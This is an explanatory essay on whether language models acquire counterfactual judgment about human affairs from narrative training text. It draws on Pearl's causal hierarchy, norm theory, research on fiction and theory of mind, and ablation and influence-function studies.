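# Do language models learn counterfactual judgment about human affairs from narrative text?

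## What a counterfactual judgment about people is, and how one can be checked

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. The first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) is that the Americas would be very different if colonial powers had not invaded. People often make smaller claims of this kind about one another when they assign blame, regret a decision or explain why a marriage ended. People who never think this way tend not to improve, while pilots who go back over a near-accident and work out what they should have understood tend to do better afterwards.

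Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, learn mostly by predicting text. Much of that text is narrative, such as history, fiction, biography, news and commentary, and describes what people did and what followed. A program that has learned to predict such text may also have learned some counterfactual judgment. This is the ability to judge sensibly, without a full formal model of the situation, how things would have gone for people, groups or institutions if something had been different. It is hard to establish whether a program has this ability, partly because it is hard to say what would count as a right answer.

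### Three questions about one apology

Two brothers quarrel over money. A week later the younger one apologises, and within the month they are speaking again. Did they reconcile because he apologised?

A survey could show whether quarrels in which someone apologises mend more often than quarrels in which nobody does. A second question is whether more quarrels would mend if a mediator persuaded people to apologise who would otherwise have kept quiet. A change imposed on a situation from outside is an intervention, and the average difference it makes to an outcome across a population is its treatment effect. A third question is about these two brothers in particular, which neither the survey nor the mediator's results are. Given that he did apologise and that they did make up, would they have made up if he had said nothing? Only this third question is a counterfactual in the sense used here.

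The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three questions into a hierarchy. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call its levels seeing, doing and imagining, and they invent a clinic in which the three answers are very different. In this clinic, 74% of the patients who take a certain drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. This is because doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, who in this clinic all have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. Of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

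Apologies could easily work the same way. If people mostly apologise when they sense that the other side is ready to forgive, a survey will make apologies look more effective than they are.

The first chapter of *Causality* (Pearl, 2009) gives a three-step procedure for answering the third kind of question. It starts from a causal model, a set of equations that express each outcome in terms of its causes and unobserved background conditions, such as how angry the older brother was.

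1. Abduction: use what actually happened to infer the hidden conditions.
2. Action: change the premise, which is the altered fact from which the counterfactual starts. Here that means deleting the equation that determined whether the younger brother apologised and writing in "no apology".
3. Prediction: run the altered equations forward, with the hidden conditions from the first step, and see whether the brothers make up.

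The second step is easy to get wrong with people. Pearl's procedure keeps the brother exactly as he was and removes only the apology, for whatever reason. But a man who would refuse to apologise is probably colder than one who would, so we may mistakenly imagine the quarrel with a colder man in it. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, illustrates a related mistake with a well-known pair of sentences. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. In the first sentence, Kennedy's death stays fixed and we look for another culprit. In the second, we go back to before the shooting, suppose that Oswald doesn't shoot, and leave open whether Kennedy dies.

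An older account, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, needs no equations. They proposed that a counterfactual is true when its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its premise holds. So we look for the world most like ours in which the younger brother kept silent, and see whether the two are speaking. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. The philosopher Kit Fine pointed out that it seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world in which someone had disconnected the switch and nothing happened looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Pearl answers that disconnecting the switch is not part of the smallest change that gets the button pressed, so his procedure leaves it connected. The two approaches are still closely related, because one can restate Pearl's steps as a rule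 about similarity, in which worlds that share the same history count as equally similar to ours.

### When every experiment looks the same

The second and third questions differ more than they first appear to, as an example adapted from a clinical trial in Pearl's *Causality* shows. Suppose an experiment uses a coin toss to decide whether someone apologises after a quarrel, and is large enough to leave no doubt about the figures. Half of the quarrels with an apology mend, and so do half of those without one. The treatment effect of an apology is therefore zero.

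Two different causal models (sets of rules about people, not language models) produce these figures. Let *x* be 1 if there is an apology and 0 if not, let *y* be 1 if there is a reconciliation and 0 if not, and let *u* be a hidden fact about the pair that is 1 for half of pairs and 0 for the others. In model A, *y* = *u*, so the apology has no effect. In model B, *y* = *xu* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *u*), so pairs with *u* = 1 reconcile only if there is an apology, and pairs with *u* = 0 reconcile only if there is none.

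| Kind of pair | With an apology | Without one | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always mends | mends | mends | half | none |
| Never mends | stays broken | stays broken | half | none |
| Mends only with an apology | mends | stays broken | none | half |
| Mends only without one | stays broken | mends | none | half |

Applying the three steps to the brothers, who made up after an apology, gives opposite answers under the two models, even though the evidence is the same. Under model A, their reconciliation means that *u* = 1, and with *x* set to 0 the equation still gives *y* = 1, so they would certainly have made up without the apology. Under model B, it also means that *u* = 1, but setting *x* to 0 gives *y* = 0, so they would certainly not have made up. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps between the levels exist for almost every causal model.

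Experiments help here, but they usually give only a range. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, notes that the four kinds of pair in the table are the only ones possible when both cause and result are yes-or-no. Suppose that 70% of quarrels mended with an apology and 40% mended without one. Then the "always" and "only with" pairs together make up 70% of the population, and the "always" and "only without" pairs make up 40%, so the "only with" pairs outnumber the "only without" pairs by 30 percentage points. The "only without" pairs must be among the 30% whose quarrels stay broken after an apology, so they make up between 0% and 30% of the population, and the "only with" pairs make up between 30% and 60%. If all we know about a pair is that they mended after an apology, the chance that the apology made the difference is between 30/70 and 60/70, or 43% and 86%.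 With the original figures of half and half, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) treats this as the usual situation, because an exact answer about a single case requires a fully specified causal model. Without one, the data may still limit the range of possible answers, and an extra assumption can narrow that range to a single value. If an apology never prevents a reconciliation that would otherwise have happened, the "only without" group is empty and the answer is exactly 43%. That assumption may not hold, since a clumsy apology can reopen a quarrel.

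Because of difficulties like these, the statistician Philip Dawid argued that statistics should do without counterfactual quantities, since nobody can ever observe what would have happened. Pearl replied that counterfactuals are shorthand for predictions, and that one can test them by returning to the same people. In the apology experiment, an experimenter could return to the pairs who got no apology and are still not speaking, and have one person in each pair apologise now. Under model A none of these quarrels will mend, and under model B all of them will. So experiments fail to separate the two models only if they try each pair just once.

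This reply is good for aspirin, the example in dispute, because a person's response to a painkiller probably stays much the same from one headache to the next. It is weaker for quarrels, because the test depends on the pair's disposition staying the same, and a month of silence or an earlier quarrel and reconciliation can change it.

### Which alternatives come to mind

People consider only some of the ways an event could have gone differently. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argued that an event brings alternatives to mind after it happens, some remembered and some constructed on the spot, and that the event seems abnormal when those alternatives come to mind easily. When people imagine an accident not happening, they change some features of what happened and keep others fixed, and the theory is largely about which features they change.

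People readily imagine how things would have gone if someone had not done something unusual. In one of Kahneman and Miller's stories, Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr. Smith often does. Yesterday each of them gave a man a ride and was robbed by him. Of 138 people, 88% expected Mr. Jones to feel more regret. In another story, two drivers have similar accidents, one on his regular route home and the other on a road he takes only for a change of scenery. Of 92 people, 82% thought the second driver would be more upset. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated both stories in two preregistered studies with 684 people in total and found the same tendency. An earlier experiment had also found that people award more compensation to a man shot by a robber in a shop he rarely visits than to one shot in his usual shop. When Kutscher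 and Feldman repeated this experiment, they found no significant difference in compensation, although people did see more to regret in the unusual visit.

Norm theory is often also taken to imply that people mentally undo things someone could have controlled more readily than things no one could, such as the weather. The hitchhiker and accident stories do not test this because they vary only how unusual the act was.

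How easily people can imagine an alternative is a poor guide to what would have happened. Nothing in the accident story makes the scenic road more dangerous than the regular one. Norm theory explains which counterfactuals people raise and why some are painful to think about.

### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune until it predicts text well. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each piece of an enormous body of text from what came before. In post-training, the developers shape the pretrained model into an assistant, using worked examples, people's feedback and rewards for good answers. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

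If a chatbot judges quarrels shrewdly, that skill could come from novels in the pretraining text, from graders who rewarded sensible advice, or from the extra steps. The direct way to find the source is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient, such as a kind of training text, to see what changes.

Judgments about people also depend on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel or intend and to predict their behaviour from it. Psychologists often test it with stories about a character who is mistaken about something. We need it to judge the brothers' case, because whether they would have made up without an apology depends partly on how the older one would have interpreted the silence.

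Contamination means that a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The hitchhiker story is an obvious candidate. Kutscher and Feldman found that more than 3,200 works had cited Kahneman and Miller's article, and that over 900 of those mentioned exceptions or routines along with regret or counterfactuals. A language model that picks Mr. Jones may therefore be reproducing a famous result rather than judging the case.

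### Four yardsticks

Nobody can look up what would have happened, so anyone who wants to score a counterfactual judgment has to score it against something else.

The cleanest option is to make up the rules. A fully specified causal model fixes the answer to every question at all three levels, as Bareinboim and colleagues emphasise, so a tester can describe the invented clinic, or model B, and mark the reply by arithmetic. New rules are easy to write, which helps against contamination. A high score is good evidence that a language model can work out what follows from a premise, but no evidence that it can judge how real brothers would behave, because the tester supplied the rules for their behaviour.

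Comparing a model's answers with people's answers is a check that can be used for real brothers. People judge many counterfactuals quickly and alike. Pearl's *Causality* observes that most would agree Bill Clinton's place in history would be different had he never met Monica Lewinsky, while few would say the same had he skipped breakfast yesterday. A model that could not tell these apart would lack an ability that nearly everyone has. Beyond that, the value of agreement depends on the question. If the question is whom others would blame, people's answers are close to being the fact itself. If it is whether the quarrel would have mended, their answers are only opinions, and most people may be wrong. The wording also matters a good deal. In the original hitchhiker study, most people thought Mr. Jones would feel more regret, but 77% thought others would criticise Mr. Smith more severely, so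 a model that agrees with people on one question may not agree with them on a closely related one.

Real experiments are the best check on whether a model's beliefs about people are true. Testers can ask it to forecast a treatment effect and compare the forecast with the measured result, preferably from a study that appeared after the training data ended. This check has the limit shown by the apology example, where a forecaster who predicted "no effect" would be right without knowing whether the brothers made peace because of the apology. No ordinary trial could settle that question, since, as Pearl says of patients, we cannot test the same person both with and without the treatment. Where the figures are 70% and 40%, an experiment can at least rule out some answers. With no other information about the pair, a model that put the chance that the apology mattered at 20% would be wrong, but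 an estimate of 60% might be right and the experiment could not tell us whether it was.

Many of the counterfactuals that people care about most, such as whether an alliance or a marriage could have survived, can never be tested by experiment, so we can judge only the quality of the explanation. Pearl's steps are a fair checklist for this, even without equations. A good explanation uses what happened to infer the hidden circumstances, changes the premise, leaves alone whatever did not depend on it, and reaches the outcome through things people are known to do. An explanation that fails on these points deserves a low mark whatever its conclusion. Passing is much weaker evidence, because opposite conclusions can both have good explanations. In the case of the brothers, "They had never stayed angry for more than a month" fits model A, and "he had waited twenty years to hear the word sorry" fits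 model B. Both would be sensible things to say, and a program trained on thousands of novels can write either.

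## What narrative text could teach, and what it leaves out

A survey of quarrels might record who apologised and who made up. A novel about one quarrel usually contains much more, including what each person wanted, nearly did and later regretted. Some of this is explicitly counterfactual. A character who lies awake thinking she should have written to her brother before he sailed is judging how things would have gone if she had, and the rest of the plot often shows whether the author agrees with her.

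Pretraining can make use of this without anyone pointing it out. Suppose a woman in a novel finds a letter her husband has hidden, and the model has to predict the next sentence. Whether she reads the letter, burns it or puts it back depends on what she suspects and how she has behaved so far. A model that has kept track of her suspicions and behaviour will predict better than one that has only learned how novelists write about letters, and training adjusts the network towards better predictions. Over enough novels, this could produce a working knowledge of people that also applies to situations no book describes.

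### Stories as simulations, and models of authors

The psychologists Mar and Oatley argue in *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience* that literary stories are simulations of the social world. We understand single causes of behaviour quite well. People in love want to be together, and an injured person wants to hit back. It is much harder to predict what someone will do when hurt by a person they love, and novels explore such cases at length. Mar and Oatley compare stories to the simulations used in weather forecasting, which are needed because wind, pressure and humidity interact.

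A weakness in the idea is that novelists, unlike forecasters, can't check their simulations against what happens the next day. They find out only whether readers believed the story, and readers may all share the same mistake.

Another problem is that a language model has access only to a writer's words, not to the writer's mind. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting the words can be enough to learn something about the mind. Writers' beliefs and desires shape their intentions, which shape what they write, so a model that infers what a writer believes will be better at predicting what comes next. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone with this very rare belief would believe.

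Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels showing who wrote each one. When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% were consistent with a type B author, and the rest were consistent only with type O. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five statements. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time. So the network had learned to imitate particular types of author from a collection that contradicted itself.

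Andreas also gives examples from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first and was wrong. Changing one fact about a person changed the prediction in a sensible way. But the same model also contradicted itself, writing that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died and that their mother had always made it for them as a child. Andreas therefore claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of what people believe and want. Such errors are evidence about models from 2022, but only weak evidence about current ones.

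The encyclopedia is good evidence that predicting text can produce a model of the author. It is weaker evidence that predicting text can teach judgment about human affairs, because even a perfect model of a novelist would include the novelist's mistakes about people.

### Whether novels teach people to read minds

If stories are simulations, people should learn from them too. In an article for the British Psychological Society, Oatley compares fiction to a flight simulator and predicts that people who read a lot of it will be more socially skilled than people who read non-fiction.

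The best-known experiments on this are David Kidd and Emanuele Castano's, from 2013. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*, an annotated edition of their paper, describes the first experiment, in which 86 people each read a short piece of literary fiction or non-fiction and then took two tests. One was a false-belief task, which asks what someone with a mistaken belief will do. The other, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, asks people to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. Readers of literary fiction did better on the eyes test but not on the false-belief task, perhaps because almost everyone found that task easy.

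Four more experiments, with 114, 69, 72 and 356 people, compared literary fiction with popular fiction, and two of them included a group that read nothing. Readers of literary fiction recognised emotions better than readers of popular fiction each time, though in the second of the five experiments the overall effect was only marginally significant. The fourth and fifth also used a harder test of inferring a character's thoughts and feelings from a few cues. In the fourth, readers of literary fiction got 89% of the items right and readers of popular fiction 85%. In the fifth, the largest, the two groups differed only on the easier items, scoring 98% and 96%.

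Other psychologists have had trouble repeating this. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists six attempts, of which four failed, one was mixed and one succeeded. One of the failures, by Maria Panero and colleagues, combined three separate studies, as OnFiction (2016) reported. Kidd and Castano objected that Panero's group had failed to exclude people who never read the texts. The group answered, in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves...*, that the original pattern was still missing in Kidd and Castano's preferred reanalysis of the data. The one success is reported in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, by van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues. They first analysed the original p-values and concluded that these were weak evidence, but the results of their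 own replication largely agreed with Kidd and Castano's.

A larger body of research suggests that reading fiction has a small cognitive benefit. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, combined 70 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21). At that size, a random person from the fiction group would outscore one from the comparison group about 54% of the time. The benefit was significant only for empathy and for working out mental states, and it was smaller when the comparison group read non-fiction than when it read nothing. Wimmer and colleagues also combined 114 studies of lifetime reading and found a correlation of 0.16 between reading fiction and cognitive skills, with the strongest link to verbal ability. They leave open whether reading is the cause.

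This evidence modestly supports the flight-simulator idea, but it is a poor guide to what language models can learn. The people in these experiments had spent decades among other people before they read their one short passage. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a single reading can't work as regular training does, and may only put readers in a frame of mind for thinking about others. A language model has no social experience, so nearly everything it knows about people has to come from text. Naming the emotion in a photograph is also a very different task from judging what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A more direct test is to remove fiction from a model's training text and see which abilities the model loses.

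### Why records of what happened are not enough

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that reading could teach counterfactual judgment, however much a model reads. For any set of causal rules that could produce the events we observe, some other set would produce exactly the same observations but imply a different result if someone intervened. For almost any set of rules, there is also another that matches it on every observation and every experiment but implies a different answer to some counterfactual question, as the two models of apology did.

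"Almost" here means that if we picked a set of rules at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of picking an exception would be zero. More data would not help, because the rival rules would produce the same data however much we collected.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by constructing the rivals. To match the observations, they can usually let a single hidden factor determine everything, so that nothing we observe affects anything else we observe. To match the experiments as well, they take two kinds of case that respond differently to some change and swap their responses with a small probability. This leaves every experimental result the same but changes what would have happened to some individuals.

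Pearl applied this kind of reasoning to machine learning in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A shop's sales records alone cannot show what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers would behave differently. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues similarly that language models struggle when a question changes the facts because they learn only from data about what did happen.

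This would be close to decisive if a language model's training text only recorded events, but a good deal of it is about causes.

### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem. One way to learn that air gets colder with altitude is to measure temperature and altitude in many places and work out how they are related. Another is to read the Wikipedia article. The article is also data, but its writer has already stated the causal fact.

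Zečević and colleagues' main example is chocolate. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. You can't tell from the figures alone whether chocolate produces laureates or national wealth produces both. But anyone who has read that wealth causes both can correctly answer that handing out chocolate would not produce more laureates, without analysing any figures. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. On this view, the model is a "causal parrot" and will repeat false causal claims as readily as true ones.

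Zečević and colleagues asked language models 20 questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, a German model called Luminous got 50%, and Meta's OPT, which often just repeated the question, got 20%. The newer GPT-4 got all of them right, but some of the questions had been online before its training, so it may have seen them. It also correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. The researchers did not flag these questions as ones it might have seen in training. GPT-4 could not have read what Quab causes in an encyclopedia, so it must at least have learned a pattern of inference that works on new material.

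The conjecture is therefore too strong if it means that models only recite individual facts. Zečević and colleagues admit that they cannot prove it, because that would require tracing each answer to its source in the training data and showing that repeating it was the best strategy. They also accept that a model is "causal" about a question if it has the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from. They do establish that a model can give correct causal answers without working them out, which is a good reason to distrust tests built from well-known facts.

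### Learning from other people's experiments

A second reply to the theorem is that a model can learn about interventions without making any. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), scientific text is full of claims about what happens when someone changes something, and the patterns in those claims follow real causal structure because the people who wrote them understood it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, similarly argue that the results of an experiment are still evidence about an intervention when we read about them instead of doing the experiment ourselves.

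Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a program that learned only by imitating recordings of an expert. Each recording involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a target variable as high as possible. In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the program act on its own in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It carried out the experiments, found D's influence on E, and scored close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler strategies, including ones that relied on correlations. It could not do this when it could only observe the new systems.

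Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is more relevant to stories. A program had to pick the right object from a group. In training, the right object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the examples didn't show which feature mattered. But some programs also learned to predict a written explanation that mentioned only the shape. When the researchers later separated the features, those programs tended to choose by shape, and programs trained with explanations about colour or texture tended to choose by those. Novels and histories are full of explanations that single out one cause, such as the remark that she left because of the lie and would have put up with the debts.

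Finally, they tested Chinchilla, a large language model trained only to predict text, on a written version of a related task. The model was given four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, and then had to work out that a third feature mattered in a new case. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

These experiments refute the general claim that a program trained on passive data can never learn more than correlations, but they are much more limited as evidence about counterfactual judgment. As Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, the systems in the experiments had only a handful of variables and no feedback loops. The program succeeded because it could run new experiments when it needed an answer, which a model cannot do when asked whether a particular marriage would have survived. *Counterfactual reasoning*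 (2025) comes closer to such questions and reports preliminary evidence that models can learn to generate counterfactual stories, but those models did not learn from natural language.

The reply is also stronger for some subjects than for others. Someone has probably tested a physics textbook's claim about what happens if you clamp a spring, but nobody has tested a biographer's claim that a politician would have won if he had apologised sooner. The biographer has evidence about the politician and general knowledge about voters, and has to make assumptions to connect them. The theorem rules out getting the answer from the data without assumptions, for people as well as for language models. So a model that learns about people from narrative text will rely largely on the writers' assumptions, and there are reasons to think that some of these are systematically wrong.

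### Which events people write about

Writers choose what to leave out of a story, and they leave out most things. Mar and Oatley quote Robert Louis Stevenson, who wrote that life is "monstrous, infinite, illogical, abrupt and poignant" while a work of art is neat and self-contained. They think this is part of what makes fiction useful, because a simplified story shows more clearly how people's goals affect what they do. But the selection also makes stories a biased sample of events. Weather in a story usually serves the plot or mood, and Chekhov advised against putting a loaded rifle on stage if nobody is going to fire it, whereas most rifles in real life sit unused. A reader who took stories as a guide to what usually happens would greatly overestimate how often such details matter.

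News and history have a similar problem, because writers rarely mention things that came to nothing. Suppose officials ignore 1,000 warnings and disaster follows 10 of them. If histories describe all 10 but only 5 of the other 990, two-thirds of the ignored warnings in the books lead to disaster, while the real figure is 1%. A model trained on these books could become very good at predicting the text of similar books and still greatly overestimate how often ignored warnings lead to disaster.

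Knowing that a story is fiction does not fully protect people from this sort of error. Wimmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which readers picked up false information from fiction, even though they knew that novelists do not always stick to the facts.

Historians also know how things turned out, which can make them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was bound to happen. Europe got through the Agadir crisis of 1911 without a general war and then had one in 1914, and a historian can write a convincing account of why each outcome was to be expected. The philosopher Daniel Nolan suggests asking why the war broke out in 1914 and not in 1911, so that the historian looks for what was different. In *The Possibilities of History*, he also cites evidence that people find events less inevitable after thinking about points where things could have gone another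 way. Text that discusses such points well might therefore correct some of the bias in other text.

### The historians' dispute over "what if"

Many historians think such text is worthless. The most thorough attack is *Altered Pasts*, by the historian Richard Evans. Sunstein's review of the book, *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, sets out Evans's objections and answers some of them. Evans argues that historians should find out what did happen, and that there is little or no evidence about what might have happened. He also argues that long-range speculation leaves out too many of the steps that would have followed the first change, and that it tends to express the author's wishes. For example, in 1836 an admirer of Napoleon published a history in which Napoleon conquers China, Japan and the United States.

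Evans mainly criticizes *Virtual History*, a collection of essays edited by the historian Niall Ferguson. Ferguson wanted to show that history is not predetermined, but without admitting idle fantasy. His rule was to consider only alternatives that people considered at the time, as shown by surviving evidence from the period. This excludes a great deal, including his own example of everyone in Paris suddenly growing wings.

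But the rule tests only the premise. Ferguson speculates that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe might have ended up with something like today's European Union. British ministers did consider staying out, so the premise passes. Evans objects that Ferguson's conclusion depends on German war aims being more modest if Britain had been neutral, and says there is no evidence that they would have been.

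The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed a fuller set of tests in their 1996 collection on counterfactuals in world politics. A good counterfactual, in their view, should:

- specify clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow;
- connect the two by principles that are consistent with each other and with the change itself;
- alter as few well-established historical facts as possible;
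- fit well-established theories;
- fit well-established statistical patterns;
- have further implications that one can check against evidence from the real world.

The last of these is especially useful because it makes a counterfactual partly testable. If Germany's aims would have been modest had Britain stayed neutral, then German plans from before Britain entered the war should already look modest, and historians can read those plans.

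Sunstein argues that historians cannot avoid counterfactuals, because calling something a cause makes a claim about what would have happened without it. Evans himself calls the escalating violence of the Nazi storm troopers the "key factor" in the rise of Nazism, which suggests that without it the Nazis might not have come to power. If Sunstein is right, ordinary history books contain counterfactual claims for a model to learn from wherever a historian writes "because". But Evans also remarks that historians like to list so many causes that the event would have happened even if one of them had been missing. A model that treated each of those causes as necessary would get the counterfactual wrong.

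In reply to Evans, Nolan agrees that long, detailed alternative histories are marginal to good historical work. But he thinks that to explain events and assign praise and blame, historians need to consider short-range alternatives that were real possibilities at the time. For example, Nolan thinks it is plainly true that Abraham Lincoln would still have been president in June 1865 if John Wilkes Booth had failed to kill him that April, since there was no second gunman waiting. But he thinks the question of who would then have been president in 1990 has no good answer, because many histories with different presidents that year are equally good candidates for what would have followed. On this view, a counterfactual is true only if it holds in all of the best candidates.

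Popular "what if" writing rarely stops where the candidate outcomes start to diverge, because the details make it fun to read. Sunstein's review opens with a smoothly written parody of the genre, in which the Supreme Court rules for Al Gore in 2000. By the end of the second paragraph, the Senate has ratified a climate treaty, John McCain is in his second term, and Barack Obama is a law professor commenting on who will win the 2016 election. Later in the review, Sunstein explains why the treaty was unlikely. Developing countries, including China, had long been unenthusiastic about such an agreement, and the Senate would probably not have ratified one without them. A model could learn to write the parody from almost any alternative history, but learning to correct it would require text in which someone checks whether each step could have happened.

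## What changes when the training text changes

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two copies of BERT from scratch, each on 2 billion words, to find out what novels teach a language model. BERT, a 2018 model from Google, learns by guessing a hidden word from the words on either side of it. They trained one copy only on Wikipedia, and for the other they replaced a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels, many of them romance and fantasy.

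The Wikipedia-only copy correctly guessed 65% of the hidden words in Wikipedia articles that neither copy had seen, and the mixed copy guessed 63%. On unseen novels, the Wikipedia-only copy scored 54% and the mixed copy 66%. Roland and So put the mixed copy's advantage on fiction at 1.03 bits per word, which means it typically gave the correct word about twice the probability that the Wikipedia-only copy did.

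The mixed copy did slightly worse on Wikipedia overall, but it did better there on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him" and "them", "know" and "want", and "could" and "would". This is more interesting than its improvement on novels, which is unsurprising. The words on which it did worst by comparison included first names such as Michelle and Ronnie. Roland and So's explanation is that a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced, so predicting it depends on keeping track of people through a passage, and novels give a lot of practice at that.

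The researchers also examined 50 passages from unseen novels, one per author, choosing the passage where training on fiction had helped most. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point in the story. In one, a man clenches his jaw at a woman's hospital bedside, and she takes this as a sign that he wants to argue. The largest gains therefore came where characters were reading one another's intentions, which gives some support to the view that novels teach judgment about people. But they also came at dramatic moments, which are more common in stories than in life.

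### Why predicting "would" is not enough

Grammar is enough to restore a hidden "would" in the sentence "If she had apologised, he would have forgiven her", so the word's presence on that list does not show that novels teach counterfactuals. If we hide "forgiven" instead, the model has to choose between "forgiven", "ignored" and "despised", which requires some idea of what he was like. Counterfactual judgment depends on this second kind of guess, but Roland and So's result concerns the first.

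Many uses of "would" aren't counterfactual, as in "he said he would call" or "every summer they would drive to the coast". Roland and So also found that "wouldn't" and "couldn't" never appeared outside quotation marks in their Wikipedia test passages. The mixed copy may simply have become better at predicting how people talk.

The experiment has two other limits. First, it varies only the fiction in the training text. Wikipedia is full of biography and history, so the copy trained without novels still learned from many narratives about what people did and what followed. Second, BERT is tiny by current standards. It fills in blanks and cannot hold a conversation, so nobody can ask it whether two brothers would have made up. Even if someone found a way to ask and both copies failed, that would be weak evidence about larger models, because some social abilities appear only in models trained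 on far more text and with far more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

### Looking for the source in larger models

Developers routinely run ablations on bigger models, usually to decide which data to keep. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open collection of three trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), explains the usual method. The researchers changed one thing about the data, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on the result, and compared it with a model that had the same architecture and training procedure but used the unchanged data. They scored the models on eight tests of abilities such as question answering and common-sense reasoning.

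Researchers could use this method to remove stories from the training text and then ask the model about quarrels. But no published ablation appears to vary narrative text and score the resulting models on counterfactual questions about people. Roland and So's ablation is the nearest, but they did not ask such questions.

A good test would probably need three models trained on equal amounts of text. The first would train on the ordinary mixture. The second would train on the same mixture, but with the stories replaced by text that has few people in it, such as technical manuals. The third would have the stories replaced by text that is about people but doesn't tell stories, such as psychology textbooks. If the second model judged quarrels badly and the third judged them well, then reading about people mattered and the story form added little. The test would be expensive because each model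 needs its own pretraining, and it would take several runs of each to tell small differences from chance.

Another approach, which takes less computation, starts from a finished model and tries to trace its answers back to particular documents. Researchers usually do this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without a given document. They avoid the retraining by estimating how the document changed the model's parameters and how slightly reversing that change would alter the answer. The result is a counterfactual estimate, but researchers can check it by retraining the model, which they can't do for most counterfactuals about people.

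Researchers have mostly used this tool to study other subjects. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced answers to reasoning problems back to pretraining documents, examined the 500 most influential ones for each question, and used retraining experiments to justify the method. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) did similar work on examples used to improve models' mathematics and programming. A study of social answers would also face a problem raised in *Under the Influence* (2026). A document can score highly because of a feature that merely tends to accompany the one being studied. Suppose we ask a model whether the older brother would have forgiven the younger one, and the most influential documents are family novels. The novels might have taught the model how forgiveness works, or they might score highly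 just because they contain many conversations between brothers. *Under the Influence* tests for this by splitting a collection into text that has a chosen property and text that lacks it.

Researchers can also follow an ability as it develops, because the makers of some open models publish snapshots taken during training. Two groups did this with OLMo 2, using the same 192 short passages. In each passage, one character moves an object, and another character, who may or may not have seen this, goes to look for it. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, by Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance on these passages, and they did so late in the first stage of pretraining. The smallest OLMo 2 model never did, despite being trained on a large amount of text, and neither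 did any model in the older Pythia family, which was trained on about a tenth as much text or less. Models generally learned earlier to report simple facts about the scene, such as where the object was.

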